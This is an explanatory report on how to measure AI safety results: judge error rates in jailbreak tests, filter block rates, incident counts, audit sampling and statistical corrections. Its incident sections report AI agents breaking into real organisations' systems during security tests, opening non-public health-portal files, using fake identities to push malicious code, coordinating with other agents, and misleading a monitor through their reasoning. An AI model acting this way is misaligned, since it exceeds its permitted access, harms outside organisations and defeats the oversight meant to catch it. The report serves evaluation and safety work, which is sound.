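|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Attack B | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Attack A was the most effective of the eight when scored by the keyword rule or the classifier, and the least effective when scored by the AI judge. For attack B, the AI judge counted 56 successes and the classifier counted none, so the AI judge wasn't always the strictest. Nguyen and colleagues also read one model's 50 responses to attack A, all of which the keyword rule had counted as successes, and found that 31 only restated the request. They had no other human labels, so most of their results show that the scoring methods differ but not which one is right.

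Two other studies did compare an AI judge with people. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept audio, annotators labelled 500 responses as safe or unsafe without seeing the judge's verdicts. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 responses.

| Study | Harmless responses the judge called harmful | Harmful responses the judge missed | Harmful according to the judge | Harmful according to people |
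|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 43 of 314 (14%) | 3 of 186 (2%) | 226 | 186 |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 10 of about 75 (13%) | 26 of about 195 (13%) | about 179 | about 195 |

The percentages in the second row differ from the study's reported 3.7% and 9.6% because the study seems to have divided both kinds of error by all 270 responses. Its reported precision of 94.4% allows a rough estimate of how many responses were harmful and how many were harmless.

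*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* concludes that its attack success rates are lower bounds, since the harmful responses its judge missed outnumbered its false alarms in the labelled sample, where about 72% of responses were harmful. But the same judge would report a rate of about 17% for a model that gave harmful responses only 5% of the time, because false alarms outnumber misses when harm is rare. The same was true of the detector that checked 100,000 conversations.

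The worst results for AI judges come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four models under attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four existing judges did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. One of them was HarmBench, which had closely matched human judgments in 2024. Its accuracy on unaltered requests ranged from 45% to 58%, depending on which model had written the responses.

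The choice of responses probably explains much of the near-chance accuracy. People labelled only responses that a version of StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which make up most of a typical test and which almost any judge gets right, so that figure doesn't apply to a whole test. It is still a serious problem, because reported counts of successful attacks include only responses that some judge marked as harmful. The most useful figure would be the share of those responses that people considered harmless, but the study's printed counts and percentages for this contradict each other.

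The labellers also used a different standard from StrongREJECT's. They counted a response as harmful if the model went along with the request, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore come from this difference in standards.

People also find many of these responses hard to classify. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 240 responses and settled their disagreements, but still classed 108 as ambiguous or partly harmful. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (78%) and the judge Llama Guard 102 times (77%). The study deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges disagreed, so the judges would probably do better on an ordinary sample.

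A judge's false alarms also build up when an evaluator collects several responses to each request and counts the attack as successful if any one of them passes. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in K harmless responses is:

1 − (1 − f)^K

With a false alarm rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 responses is 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes an attack for which the evaluators generated up to 10,000 responses per request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate of those tested before a correction for false alarms, and the lowest after it.

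Success rates should be compared only between attacks that get the same number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack's success rate on one model was 32 percentage points higher than another's. When they allowed both attacks at most five responses per request, the first attack's rate was 50 points lower. They had also simplified how the first attack searched for a wording, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

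### Attacks that are not on the list

A filter's block rate, the share of attacks it stops, depends on which attacks the developer tried. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the attacks in a well-known collection but only 20% of a newer kind. If the newer kind makes up a tenth of real attempts, the filter blocks 91% of attempts. If attackers notice what gets through and use the newer kind half the time, the same filter blocks only about 60%, and the developer could still truthfully report that it stops 99% of the attacks in the collection.

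A low average over many attacks can also hide a weakness, because an attacker may be able to choose the one that works best. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on three models with safety training, and most got low scores. But when they took the highest-scoring jailbreak for each request, the average was between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the model. These figures may be a little high, because the highest of 37 scores is more likely to be one that the judge overestimated.

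The total number of blocked attacks is even harder to interpret. It may rise because there were more attacks or more false alarms rather than because the filter improved. It also leaves out every attack that got through.

Social media companies had a similar problem with harmful posts. Meta has published what is often called the proactive rate, which is the share of the hate speech it acted on that its software found before any user reported it. Readers can easily mistake this for the share of all hate speech that Meta removes. Internal estimates that became public in 2021 put the share removed far lower.

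Suppose users of a platform write 100,000 hateful posts. Software finds and removes 9,500 of them, and the company removes another 500 after users report them. The proactive rate, the share of removed posts that software found before users reported them, is 95%, but 90% of the hateful posts are still online. If users then stop reporting posts, the proactive rate rises to 100% and the company removes 500 fewer posts.

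Prevalence, the share of views on a platform that are of harmful content, is a better measure of what users experience. A company can estimate it by having people label a random sample of views. The sample includes posts that the software missed, and posts with more views count for more. But prevalence can make a large problem look small. If a platform has a billion views a day and 0.05% are of hateful posts, people see such posts 500,000 times a day, and a small group of users may account for most of those views.

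AI developers also test safeguards against known harm. In September 2026 Anthropic reported how its monitoring tools would have handled three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The classifiers that screen one of its released models for cyberattacks would have blocked all three. A tool that stops dangerous actions by its coding agent would have blocked two. A newer monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident that most concerned the company, because it treated the systems under attack as simulated on the basis of that reasoning.

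These tests are useful for finding weaknesses, as the third result shows. But a score of three out of three is poor evidence of how the tools would do on the next incident, and the company could test them only on incidents it had found.

### Incidents found months later

A low incident count can mean that few incidents happened or that nobody looked for them. Until late July 2026, Anthropic would presumably have reported no cases of Claude breaking into an outside organisation during a test. Then OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own records two days later.

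Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The runs were exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional target. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity, so their own incident counts would have missed it too.

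The review also missed an incident. In August, while gathering records for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had overlooked. They included a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

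That is much better evidence than the first review. But finding four known incidents doesn't show that the search finds nearly all incidents. A search that detected only 70% of them would still find all four 24% of the time. Anthropic also already knew about the four and may have designed the search with them in mind. Using Claude as the reviewer is another weakness, because a model's reasoning had already misled one of the company's monitors.

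The search also shows how a count can mislead when someone picks the wrong part of it. The figure of 9.2 million flagged records exaggerates the danger, because a record was often flagged only for containing a web address. The incident rate is no more informative. It fell from three in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, to four in 481 million records, or about one in 120 million. The drop reflects the vast number of records Anthropic added between the two searches, many of them from tests that had nothing to do with cyberattacks, rather than a 2,500-fold improvement in Claude's safety.

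In July, Anthropic thought its three incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the training that is supposed to make a model behave as its developers intend. By September, after further analysis, it had concluded that Claude had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether the systems were real. This reassessment would have raised a count of alignment failures without any new incidents.

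OpenAI was also slow to discover an incident. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, this happened in June, while OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data. The portal held aggregate statistics, and officials don't believe the agent saw anyone's medical records.

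OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, in a message to a general email inbox. NDTV Profit's *'Utterly Unacceptable'* adds that the company found it while reviewing unrelated cases of unexpected behaviour. (The article gives both June and 18 July as the date of the access. Even the later date would mean that the government heard nothing for over seven weeks.)

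The incident count for any recent month is therefore provisional. Several of these break-ins happened in the first half of the year, but a graph drawn in early July would have shown none of them. The count may keep rising as companies search their records more carefully, which would not mean that their newest models are more dangerous. Searching old and new records in the same way would help show whether a rise comes from more careful searching or from more dangerous models.

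### One incident, ten runs, nineteen actions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, detected an incident in its own testing within days. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. On 28 July 2026 its monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs and found that ten of them included a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused.

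AISI says that 17 of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and that the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Assuming that each run used one model, the other nine affected runs were all by Mythos 5:

| | All seven models | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 122 | 43 | 35 |
| Runs with an unsanctioned action | 10 (8%) | 9 (21%) | 1 (3%) |
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 | 17 | 2 |
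| Actions per 100 runs | 16 | 40 | 6 |

Someone could accurately report that 8% of runs went wrong, that there were 16 unsanctioned actions per 100 runs, or that two of the seven models (29%) misbehaved. The 8% depends on how often AISI used each model. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5 and it had misbehaved at the same rate, the figure would have been 21%.

None of these figures measures severity, but the share of runs is the best of them for estimating how often an agent does something unsanctioned in this exercise. The number of actions is less suitable because one agent can add many. AISI says that the 19 actions were "not separate incidents" and that most came from a single sustained effort by one agent. Reviewers might also disagree about whether creating a fake account and using it to send a message counts as one action or two.

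Even the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left. A standard margin of error for ten runs out of 122 would be too narrow, because it assumes that no run affects another.

The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them, an average of about nine each. A model that took unsanctioned actions in 8% of runs would still have a 47% chance of completing nine runs without one.

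None of these rates estimates how often the models would do such things in ordinary use, such as when someone asks Mythos 5 to summarise a contract. The agents' task was a cyberattack, and AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to find out what the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made it appear that the agent could succeed only by going outside the exercise.

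Unsanctioned actions of this kind are probably much rarer per run in ordinary use. But a popular model is run far more than 122 times, so even a very low rate could produce many incidents. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, and that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The absence of clear signs is itself an incident count, and depends on how hard people have looked.

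### Comparing versions with the same test

These counts are more useful for comparing two versions of a model than for estimating how much harm either will do. Anthropic simulated the exercise in which Mythos 5 had caused the company's worst incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. All three models faced the same exercise, so the gap is good evidence that the newer models behave better in it. Neither figure reliably estimates how often a model would attack a real system, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

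An imperfect judge can still show an improvement if its error rates stay the same. Suppose an update reduces a model's true rate of harmful responses from 40% to 10%. With the error rates from the *SARSteer* sample, the judge would report a fall from about 48% to 22%. Both figures are too high, and the drop is 26 points instead of 30, but the direction is right. *SARSteer* argues on similar grounds that its judge, if anything, understates how much its safeguard helps.

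That argument fails if the update also changes how the model writes. The new version might explain at length why a request is dangerous before refusing, and a judge that is sensitive to alarming topics could flag more of these refusals. A keyword rule could make the opposite mistake if the new version refused in words not on its list. The evaluator would have to check a sample of responses from both versions to detect either error.

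An incident count can also show that something is possible. Before July 2026, AISI had never seen an AI agent target real people with social engineering (manipulating them into helping an attack). One confirmed case showed that it could happen, whatever the true rate. Anthropic similarly learned that its pre-release tests had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real or simulated. It has now added one, which will help it notice if a later model gets worse in that situation.

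## How can a checked sample correct an automated count?

An evaluator with a large automated count but a small budget for human review can have people check a random sample of the graded cases, then use the errors they find to correct the total. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to choose the sample well and to know whether the correction applies to other cases.

Suppose a grader passes 600 of an agent's 1,000 runs. Reviewers take 100 of the passes and 100 of the failures at random, and decide for each whether the agent really did the task:

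| Grader's verdict | Runs | Checked | Real successes found | Estimated real successes in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 600 | 100 | 70 | 420 |
| Fail | 400 | 100 | 5 | 20 |

The estimated true success rate is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 44%, well below the grader's 60%. The calculation has to weight each group by its share of the runs. Dividing the 75 real successes by the 200 checked runs would give 37.5%, which is too low because the reviewers checked a larger share of the failures than of the passes.

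Another random draw would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error measures how far such estimates typically stray from the truth through the luck of the draw:

SE = √(0.6² × 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100 + 0.4² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.029

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 38% to 50%. If the evaluator repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

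### Why the failures need checking too

If the reviewers had checked only the passes, they would have known that about 420 runs were real successes, but they would have known nothing about the 400 runs that did not pass, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 42% to 82%.

The failures usually need fewer checks than the passes. Nearly all the failures are graded correctly, while the passes are a mixture of correct and incorrect grades, so most of the uncertainty comes from the passes. Checking 150 passes and 50 failures would narrow the margin from 5.7 points to 5.0 for the same amount of work. The evaluator can estimate how mixed each group is from a small pilot sample.

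The sample must also be random within each group. Reviewers who choose runs that look interesting will find more errors than is typical. Dong and colleagues had a computer shuffle the recorded failures and take them from different agents in turn, so that no single agent dominated the audit. They published the number that started the shuffle, which lets others reproduce the selection. They also left out eight runs they had used to practise labelling.

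### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The counting identity, which links the counted share q to the true rate p through the grader's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), leads to the same answer by another route. Collecting its terms in p gives q = (Se + Sp − 1) × p + (1 − Sp), and therefore:

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for scores given by AI judges.

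In the example, the grader passed an estimated 420 of 440 real successes, so Se is about 0.955. It failed 380 of the 560 other runs, so Sp is about 0.679. The formula gives (0.6 + 0.679 − 1) ÷ (0.955 + 0.679 − 1), which is again 44% because both rates came from the same sample. The formula is more useful when the evaluator has new runs that nobody has checked.

Suppose the same grader scores 1,000 runs by a weaker agent whose true success rate is 10%. It passes about 95 of the 100 real successes and 289 of the 900 other runs, for an automated success rate of about 38%. Only about 25% of those passes are real successes. An evaluator who assumed that 70% of passes and 5% of failures were real successes, as they were for the first agent, would estimate a true rate of 30%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 10% because it uses the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which have not changed.

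Applying a fixed discount repeats the mistake of carrying over the precision. Taking 30% off the first agent's 600 passes gives 420, which is nearly right, but taking 30% off the second agent's 384 gives 269 when only 100 are real. A discount chosen by judgment, such as the 75% that American intelligence agencies took off pilots' truck claims, also comes with no estimate of its error and no sample for a sceptic to recheck. It may still be the best option when nobody can inspect the results, since using the raw count means guessing that the right discount is zero.

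### A correct formula can give a vague answer

The Rogan–Gladen estimate for the second agent is right on average, but any single estimate could be far off. Lee and colleagues give its approximate standard error. If n is the number of graded runs, and the evaluator measured Sp on m₀ known failures and Se on m₁ known successes, then:

SE = √(q(1 − q) ÷ n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ m₁) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

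With 100 known failures and 100 known successes, the margin of error for the second agent is about 14 points, so the interval runs from 0% to 24%. If reviewers ignored the grader and checked 200 of the new agent's runs at random, the margin would be about four points.

Dividing by Se + Sp − 1, a quantity called Youden's J, is part of the cause. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random. Here it is 0.63, so an error of one point in the count becomes 1.6 points in the estimate. If J were 0.1, the same error would become ten points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, a 2026 paper on correcting weak judges, notes that the method assumes a judge that does better than random guessing.

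The formula can also return an impossible answer. If the grader passed only 25% of a new agent's runs, the estimated true rate would be −11%. This grader wrongly passes about 32% of bad runs, so it should pass about 32% of the runs even for an agent that never succeeds. A pass rate well below that suggests the grader's error rates differ on the new runs.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of peer reviews of scientific papers, applies this correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviewers were similar, for 65,704 pairs. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. With those error rates, if it had called 5% of a large set similar, the corrected figure would be only about 2%. To calculate intervals, the team resampled its 82 papers 10,000 times, each time randomly varying the two error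 rates to reflect chance and applying the correction. The intervals account for chance variation in the 164 pairs, but not for the possibility that GPT-5.4 might have erred differently on the other 65,000. The study acknowledges that it assumed constant error rates.

### When the grader treats two models differently

Sensitivity and specificity describe a grader together with the work it grades, so they can change from one model to the next.

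Suppose an update to the first agent leaves its true success rate at 44% but makes its failures more convincing, so the grader's specificity drops from 68% to 50% and the count rises from 60% to 70%. An evaluator who corrects the new count with the old error rates gets 60% and reports that the agent has improved by 16 points. This false improvement is larger than the 10-point rise in the uncorrected count.

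Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case that was worse. Two AI judges graded answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology, Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows what the judge Mistral Large implied:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
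|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Assuming the judge had the same error rates on both models nearly tripled the apparent lead of the wrong model. The method that got the direction right combines human and automated labels, but even its interval excluded the true difference.

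Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and treating a clear difference as a warning. A small difference doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics, chance could explain the difference between the two models' J values, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied. Fiedler chose the two subjects for contrast, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

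One common cause of error is an AI judge's preference for long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, a 2026 study of fifteen judges, found that this preference was strong in cheap judges and absent in the most capable ones. It recommends testing each judge on each task with a few trusted labels.

An automated judge that usually agrees with people can still misstate a model's score. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with the truth on 90% of cases can overstate or understate a score by up to ten points. Two models' true scores may therefore have to differ by more than 20 points to guarantee that the judge ranks them correctly.

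A judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge model answers a set of yes-or-no questions and marks other models correct when their answers match its own. If those models get right everything the judge gets right, their scores can differ only on the questions the judge got wrong. The judge marks correct answers to those questions as wrong, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

### Prediction-powered inference

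An evaluator can avoid relying on old error rates by having people check some of the runs that the report is about. Prediction-powered inference combines those few human labels with many automated ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a large set of machine predictions and a small set of real measurements. For an average, such as a success rate, the formula is:

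estimate = grader's rate on the unchecked runs − (grader's rate on the checked runs − true rate on the checked runs)

The part in brackets, which the team calls the rectifier, is the amount by which the grader overstated the success rate in the checked sample. The method subtracts that amount from the grader's rate on the unchecked runs. This works whatever errors the grader makes, as long as the checked runs are a random sample of the same kind of runs as the unchecked ones.

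Suppose the first agent makes 10,000 more runs and the grader passes 60% of them. Reviewers check another 200 runs, drawn at random, and find that 95 are real successes. By chance, the grader passed 130 of these runs instead of the expected 120 or so. The estimated success rate from the human labels alone is 47.5%, which is too high because the sample contains too many passes. The grader's pass rate in the sample is 65%, which overstates the success rate there by 17.5 points. Subtracting 17.5 points from the grader's 60% for all 10,000 runs gives a corrected estimate of 42.5%.

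This overcorrects. A pass is only about 64 points more likely than a failure to be a real success, so ten surplus passes should have added about six real successes, not ten. A later version of the method, PPI++, therefore adjusts how far the estimate follows the grader:

estimate = true rate on the checked runs + λ × (grader's rate on the unchecked runs − grader's rate on the checked runs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 leaves out the grader's results. The evaluator calculates the best value of λ from the checked sample. Here it is about 0.63, which makes the estimate 44%.

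Lee and colleagues favour Rogan–Gladen, because prediction-powered inference can give a wrong estimate if the checked runs have a different true success rate from the rest. Fiedler favours PPI++, because Rogan–Gladen can give a wrong estimate if the grader's error rates change between models. Both objections are correct, but checking a fresh random sample of each model's own runs avoids both problems. An evaluator who can do this has little reason to use error rates measured elsewhere.

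### How much human work this saves

If automated labels cost almost nothing, the share of human labels that PPI++ saves is roughly the square of the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, the correlation is about 0.64, so the saving is about 41%. With 200 human labels, the margins of error are approximately:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
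| Original prediction-powered inference | ±5.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.3 points |

A correlation of 0.3 would save only 9% of the human labels, and a grader whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth would save none. If the grader tossed a coin, the original version of prediction-powered inference would require about twice as many human labels as using no grader, because subtracting random verdicts adds noise. PPI++ would set λ near zero, giving those verdicts little weight.

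*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested the approach on six sets of machine translations that people had already scored. The 95% intervals based only on scores from an AI judge called GEMBA were very narrow and contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Combining the same judge with human scores brought that share close to 95% and gave narrower intervals than human scores alone. Even a judge that consistently prefers worse translations can help, because λ can be negative.

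Gao and colleagues also found that evaluators should nearly always compare two systems on the same inputs. Otherwise, a difference in the difficulty of the inputs can look like a difference in quality. The standard method can be overconfident when people have labelled only a few cases, and the team offers a different test for that situation.

The savings are limited where evaluators would most like them. Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge is no more accurate at a task than the model it is judging, no method of this kind can save more than half the human labels, however many automated labels it uses. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when one of the best models judged much weaker ones. The experiments date from 2024, but the limit still applies to newer judges when the model they are judging is at least as accurate.

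The Rogan–Gladen correction is often less precise than an estimate made directly from the human labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. For every judge, the direct estimate would have been more precise than using the same labels to correct the judge. By their formula, a judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers has to be correct at least 85% of the time before the correction can be more precise, even with unlimited automated labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to help on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

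### What a count of zero shows

Even if an evaluator finds no violations in 1,000 runs, violations could still happen at a low rate. If each run independently has a chance r of a violation, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)^1000. That chance is about 5% when r is 0.3%, and lower when r is higher, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the violation rate. For other large numbers of runs, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

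The 0.3% limit assumes that the evaluator would have noticed every violation. If the monitor catches only 60% of them, 0.3% is the limit on the rate of violations it would catch, and the limit for all violations is 0.3% ÷ 0.6 = 0.5%. The evaluator also has to know how the 60% was estimated. If the monitor caught 30 of 50 test violations, its real sensitivity could easily be as low as 46%, which would raise the limit for all violations to about 0.65%.

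The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct a count of zero when specificity is 1. It then reduces to p = q ÷ Se, which gives zero whatever the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 study of AI judges that monitored agents handling transactions, describes a judge that recognised only about a fifth of failure patterns and reported a rate of 0%. The study argues that such a report can't put any limit on the true rate unless people have checked some cases independently.

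Dividing 0.3% by 0.2 does not give a reliable bound of 1.5%, because the study measured the share of failure patterns that the judge detected, not the share of individual failures. If the judge cannot detect the most common pattern, it could miss far more than four in five failures, and additional clean runs would not reveal the problem.

Repeated runs can also make a clean result look stronger than it is. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of 50 tasks, each attempted 20 times, and the agent either always or never misbehaves on a given task. The evaluator then has only 50 independent observations, and the upper bound on the share of tasks where the agent misbehaves is about 6%.

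Rare events are also hard to measure with an audit sample. The detector checked 100,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, and left 98,911 unflagged, including ten harmful ones. Reviewers who check 300 of the unflagged conversations will almost certainly find no harmful ones, but their upper bound on the harmful share will still be about 1%, or nearly 1,000 missed cases. They could instead plant conversations they know to be harmful and see how many the detector catches. This takes much less work, but it is accurate only if the planted cases are as hard to detect as the real ones.

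### Reviewers who make mistakes

All these methods treat the human verdict as correct, but reviewers also make errors, which matter most in the group where real successes are rare. Suppose reviewers wrongly accept 3% of bad runs and wrongly reject 5% of good ones. Correcting for these errors raises the overall estimate in the first example only from 44% to about 45%. But it lowers the share of real successes among the runs the grader failed from 5% to about 2%, so more than half of the grader's apparent false negatives were the reviewers' mistakes.

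An evaluator can get some idea of how reliable the reviewers are by giving two of them the same cases. The share of cases on which they agree is easy to misread, because two people who mostly say "yes" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 passes, each accepts 70, and they agree on 86. If they had decided independently, they would have agreed on about 58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Kappa is (0.86 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.67.

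Different statistics can give very different impressions of the same labels. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, a 2026 study of AI judges, two human reviewers compared 200 pairs of answers and agreed on 92%. The study reports two statistics that correct for chance agreement, one of 0.84 and one of 0.918. Both reviewers apparently called the answers equivalent in 183 of the 200 pairs. If so, Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.1, because two people who nearly always say "equivalent" would agree about 91% of the time by chance. The labels may still be good, but they contain too few differences to show whether the reviewers can recognise one. Publishing the full table of both reviewers' labels lets readers see this, whichever statistic the evaluator prefers.

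The right agreement statistic also depends on how cases are assigned to reviewers. Cohen's kappa suits two fixed reviewers who both label every case. Caban recommends Fleiss' kappa for a fixed-size panel whose members change, and Krippendorff's alpha when some labels are missing. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents in Caban's survey, 26 reported no statistic that corrects for chance. Caban proposes minimum agreement of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 when a score decides whether to deploy a system. The last two thresholds are Caban's own suggestions. The human labels in the two studies of computer-use agents had agreement between 0.53 and 0.59, below all three minimums.

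Reviewers should not know what the grader decided, since they may defer to it. For the same reason, they should not know which model did the work or see each other's verdicts until they have recorded their own. Dong and colleagues kept their two groups of human reviewers from seeing the AI models' labels or each other's. The reviewers labeled 104 runs, including 30 chosen at random from those on which the two AI models had agreed. These 30 were needed to test whether the models had made the same mistake.

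An evaluator can give a reviewer some of the same runs again a few weeks later, without saying so. Changed verdicts show how much of the disagreement between reviewers comes from inconsistency rather than from different standards. METR's 68% human baseline came from a related check, in which maintainers judged patches that their projects had already accepted. Neither check finds errors that a reviewer makes every time. To find those, the evaluator needs cases whose answers are known from better evidence, such as a program that somebody has used for a year.

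Reviewers need a way to mark the cases they cannot decide. Dong and colleagues labelled five of their 150 runs "unclear" because the records did not contain enough evidence. If the verdicts on all five were wrong, the share of wrong verdicts would rise from 15.3% to 18.7%.

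## What should an evaluator ask for before accepting a reported count?

Most people who read an AI report have only the total, not the individual cases, so they can't check a sample to correct the count. They can still question the organisation that published it. The list below starts with questions that need only an email, followed by checks that take staff time. Suppose a company says that its coding agent "resolved 412 customer-reported faults in March".

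1. Write the claim as one sentence that could turn out to be false, such as "the agent repaired 412 of the 600 faults that customers reported in March". The company should agree to the wording before anyone checks it, or it can fall back on a weaker reading if the check goes badly.
2. Ask which event added one to the tally. It might be a submitted patch, a passed test, a merge, or a customer who confirmed the repair. The US Army's "intercepted" Scuds show how much can hang on one verb.
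3. Ask for the denominator and everything the company left out of it. If the agent crashed on 100 of the 600 faults and the company dropped those, its success rate rises from 69% to 82%.
4. Ask how the counter handles duplicates. Forty customers may have reported the same fault, so that one repair closed forty reports.
5. Ask for the raw logs. Nobody can recount from a summary, and a counting rule that seemed sensible in March may look wrong in June.
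6. Find out who built the counter, who ran it and what they stood to gain. Include any AI model that takes part in the test. Caban cites a study in which agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer.
7. Have someone outside the company draw a random sample of counted and uncounted cases for people to check. A company that picks the sample itself can favour good cases without meaning to.
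8. Compare the count with a total that somebody else keeps for another purpose, as analysts compared truck claims with the number of trucks North Vietnam had. If customers reopened 150 of the 412 reports within a month, the company has some explaining to do.
9. Ask what would have lowered the figure. The company may have tried three counting rules or five versions of the agent and published the best result.

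An evaluator can stop before requesting an audit sample if nobody at the company can say which event the counter recorded, because the reviewers wouldn't know what to look for.

### Testing the grader

An evaluator can test an automated grader by giving it cases with known answers. An agent that does nothing should fail, a known correct solution should pass, and the grader should catch deliberately planted errors. These control tests take little effort, and several well-known benchmarks would have failed them.

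An agent that sent only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, more than the 35% passed by an agent based on GPT-4o. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traced the empty-reply agent's passes to requests that are impossible by design, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow anyone to change. On these tasks, leaving the bookings alone counts as success. The same agent passed only 6% of the shop tasks, where fewer requests are impossible. WebArena had a similar fault, because its AI judge accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A".

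Sometimes, though, an agent is right to do nothing. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that blocking an unsafe action can be the correct outcome, and that a grader that checks only for completed tasks will score it wrongly. For an impossible request, the grader should therefore require evidence that an idle agent couldn't produce, such as a record that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer why it couldn't be changed.

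One way to handle free points is to rescale the score. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of decision-making tasks, sets random play at 0 and a strong reference program at 1:

adjusted score = (agent − random) ÷ (reference − random)

If the baseline is the idle agent's 38% instead of random play's score, a τ-bench airline score of 60% becomes (60 − 38) ÷ (100 − 38), or about 35%. This equals the agent's success rate on the possible tasks if it passed all the impossible ones. But the adjustment also removes credit from an agent that read the rules and refused properly, so fixing the grader is better.

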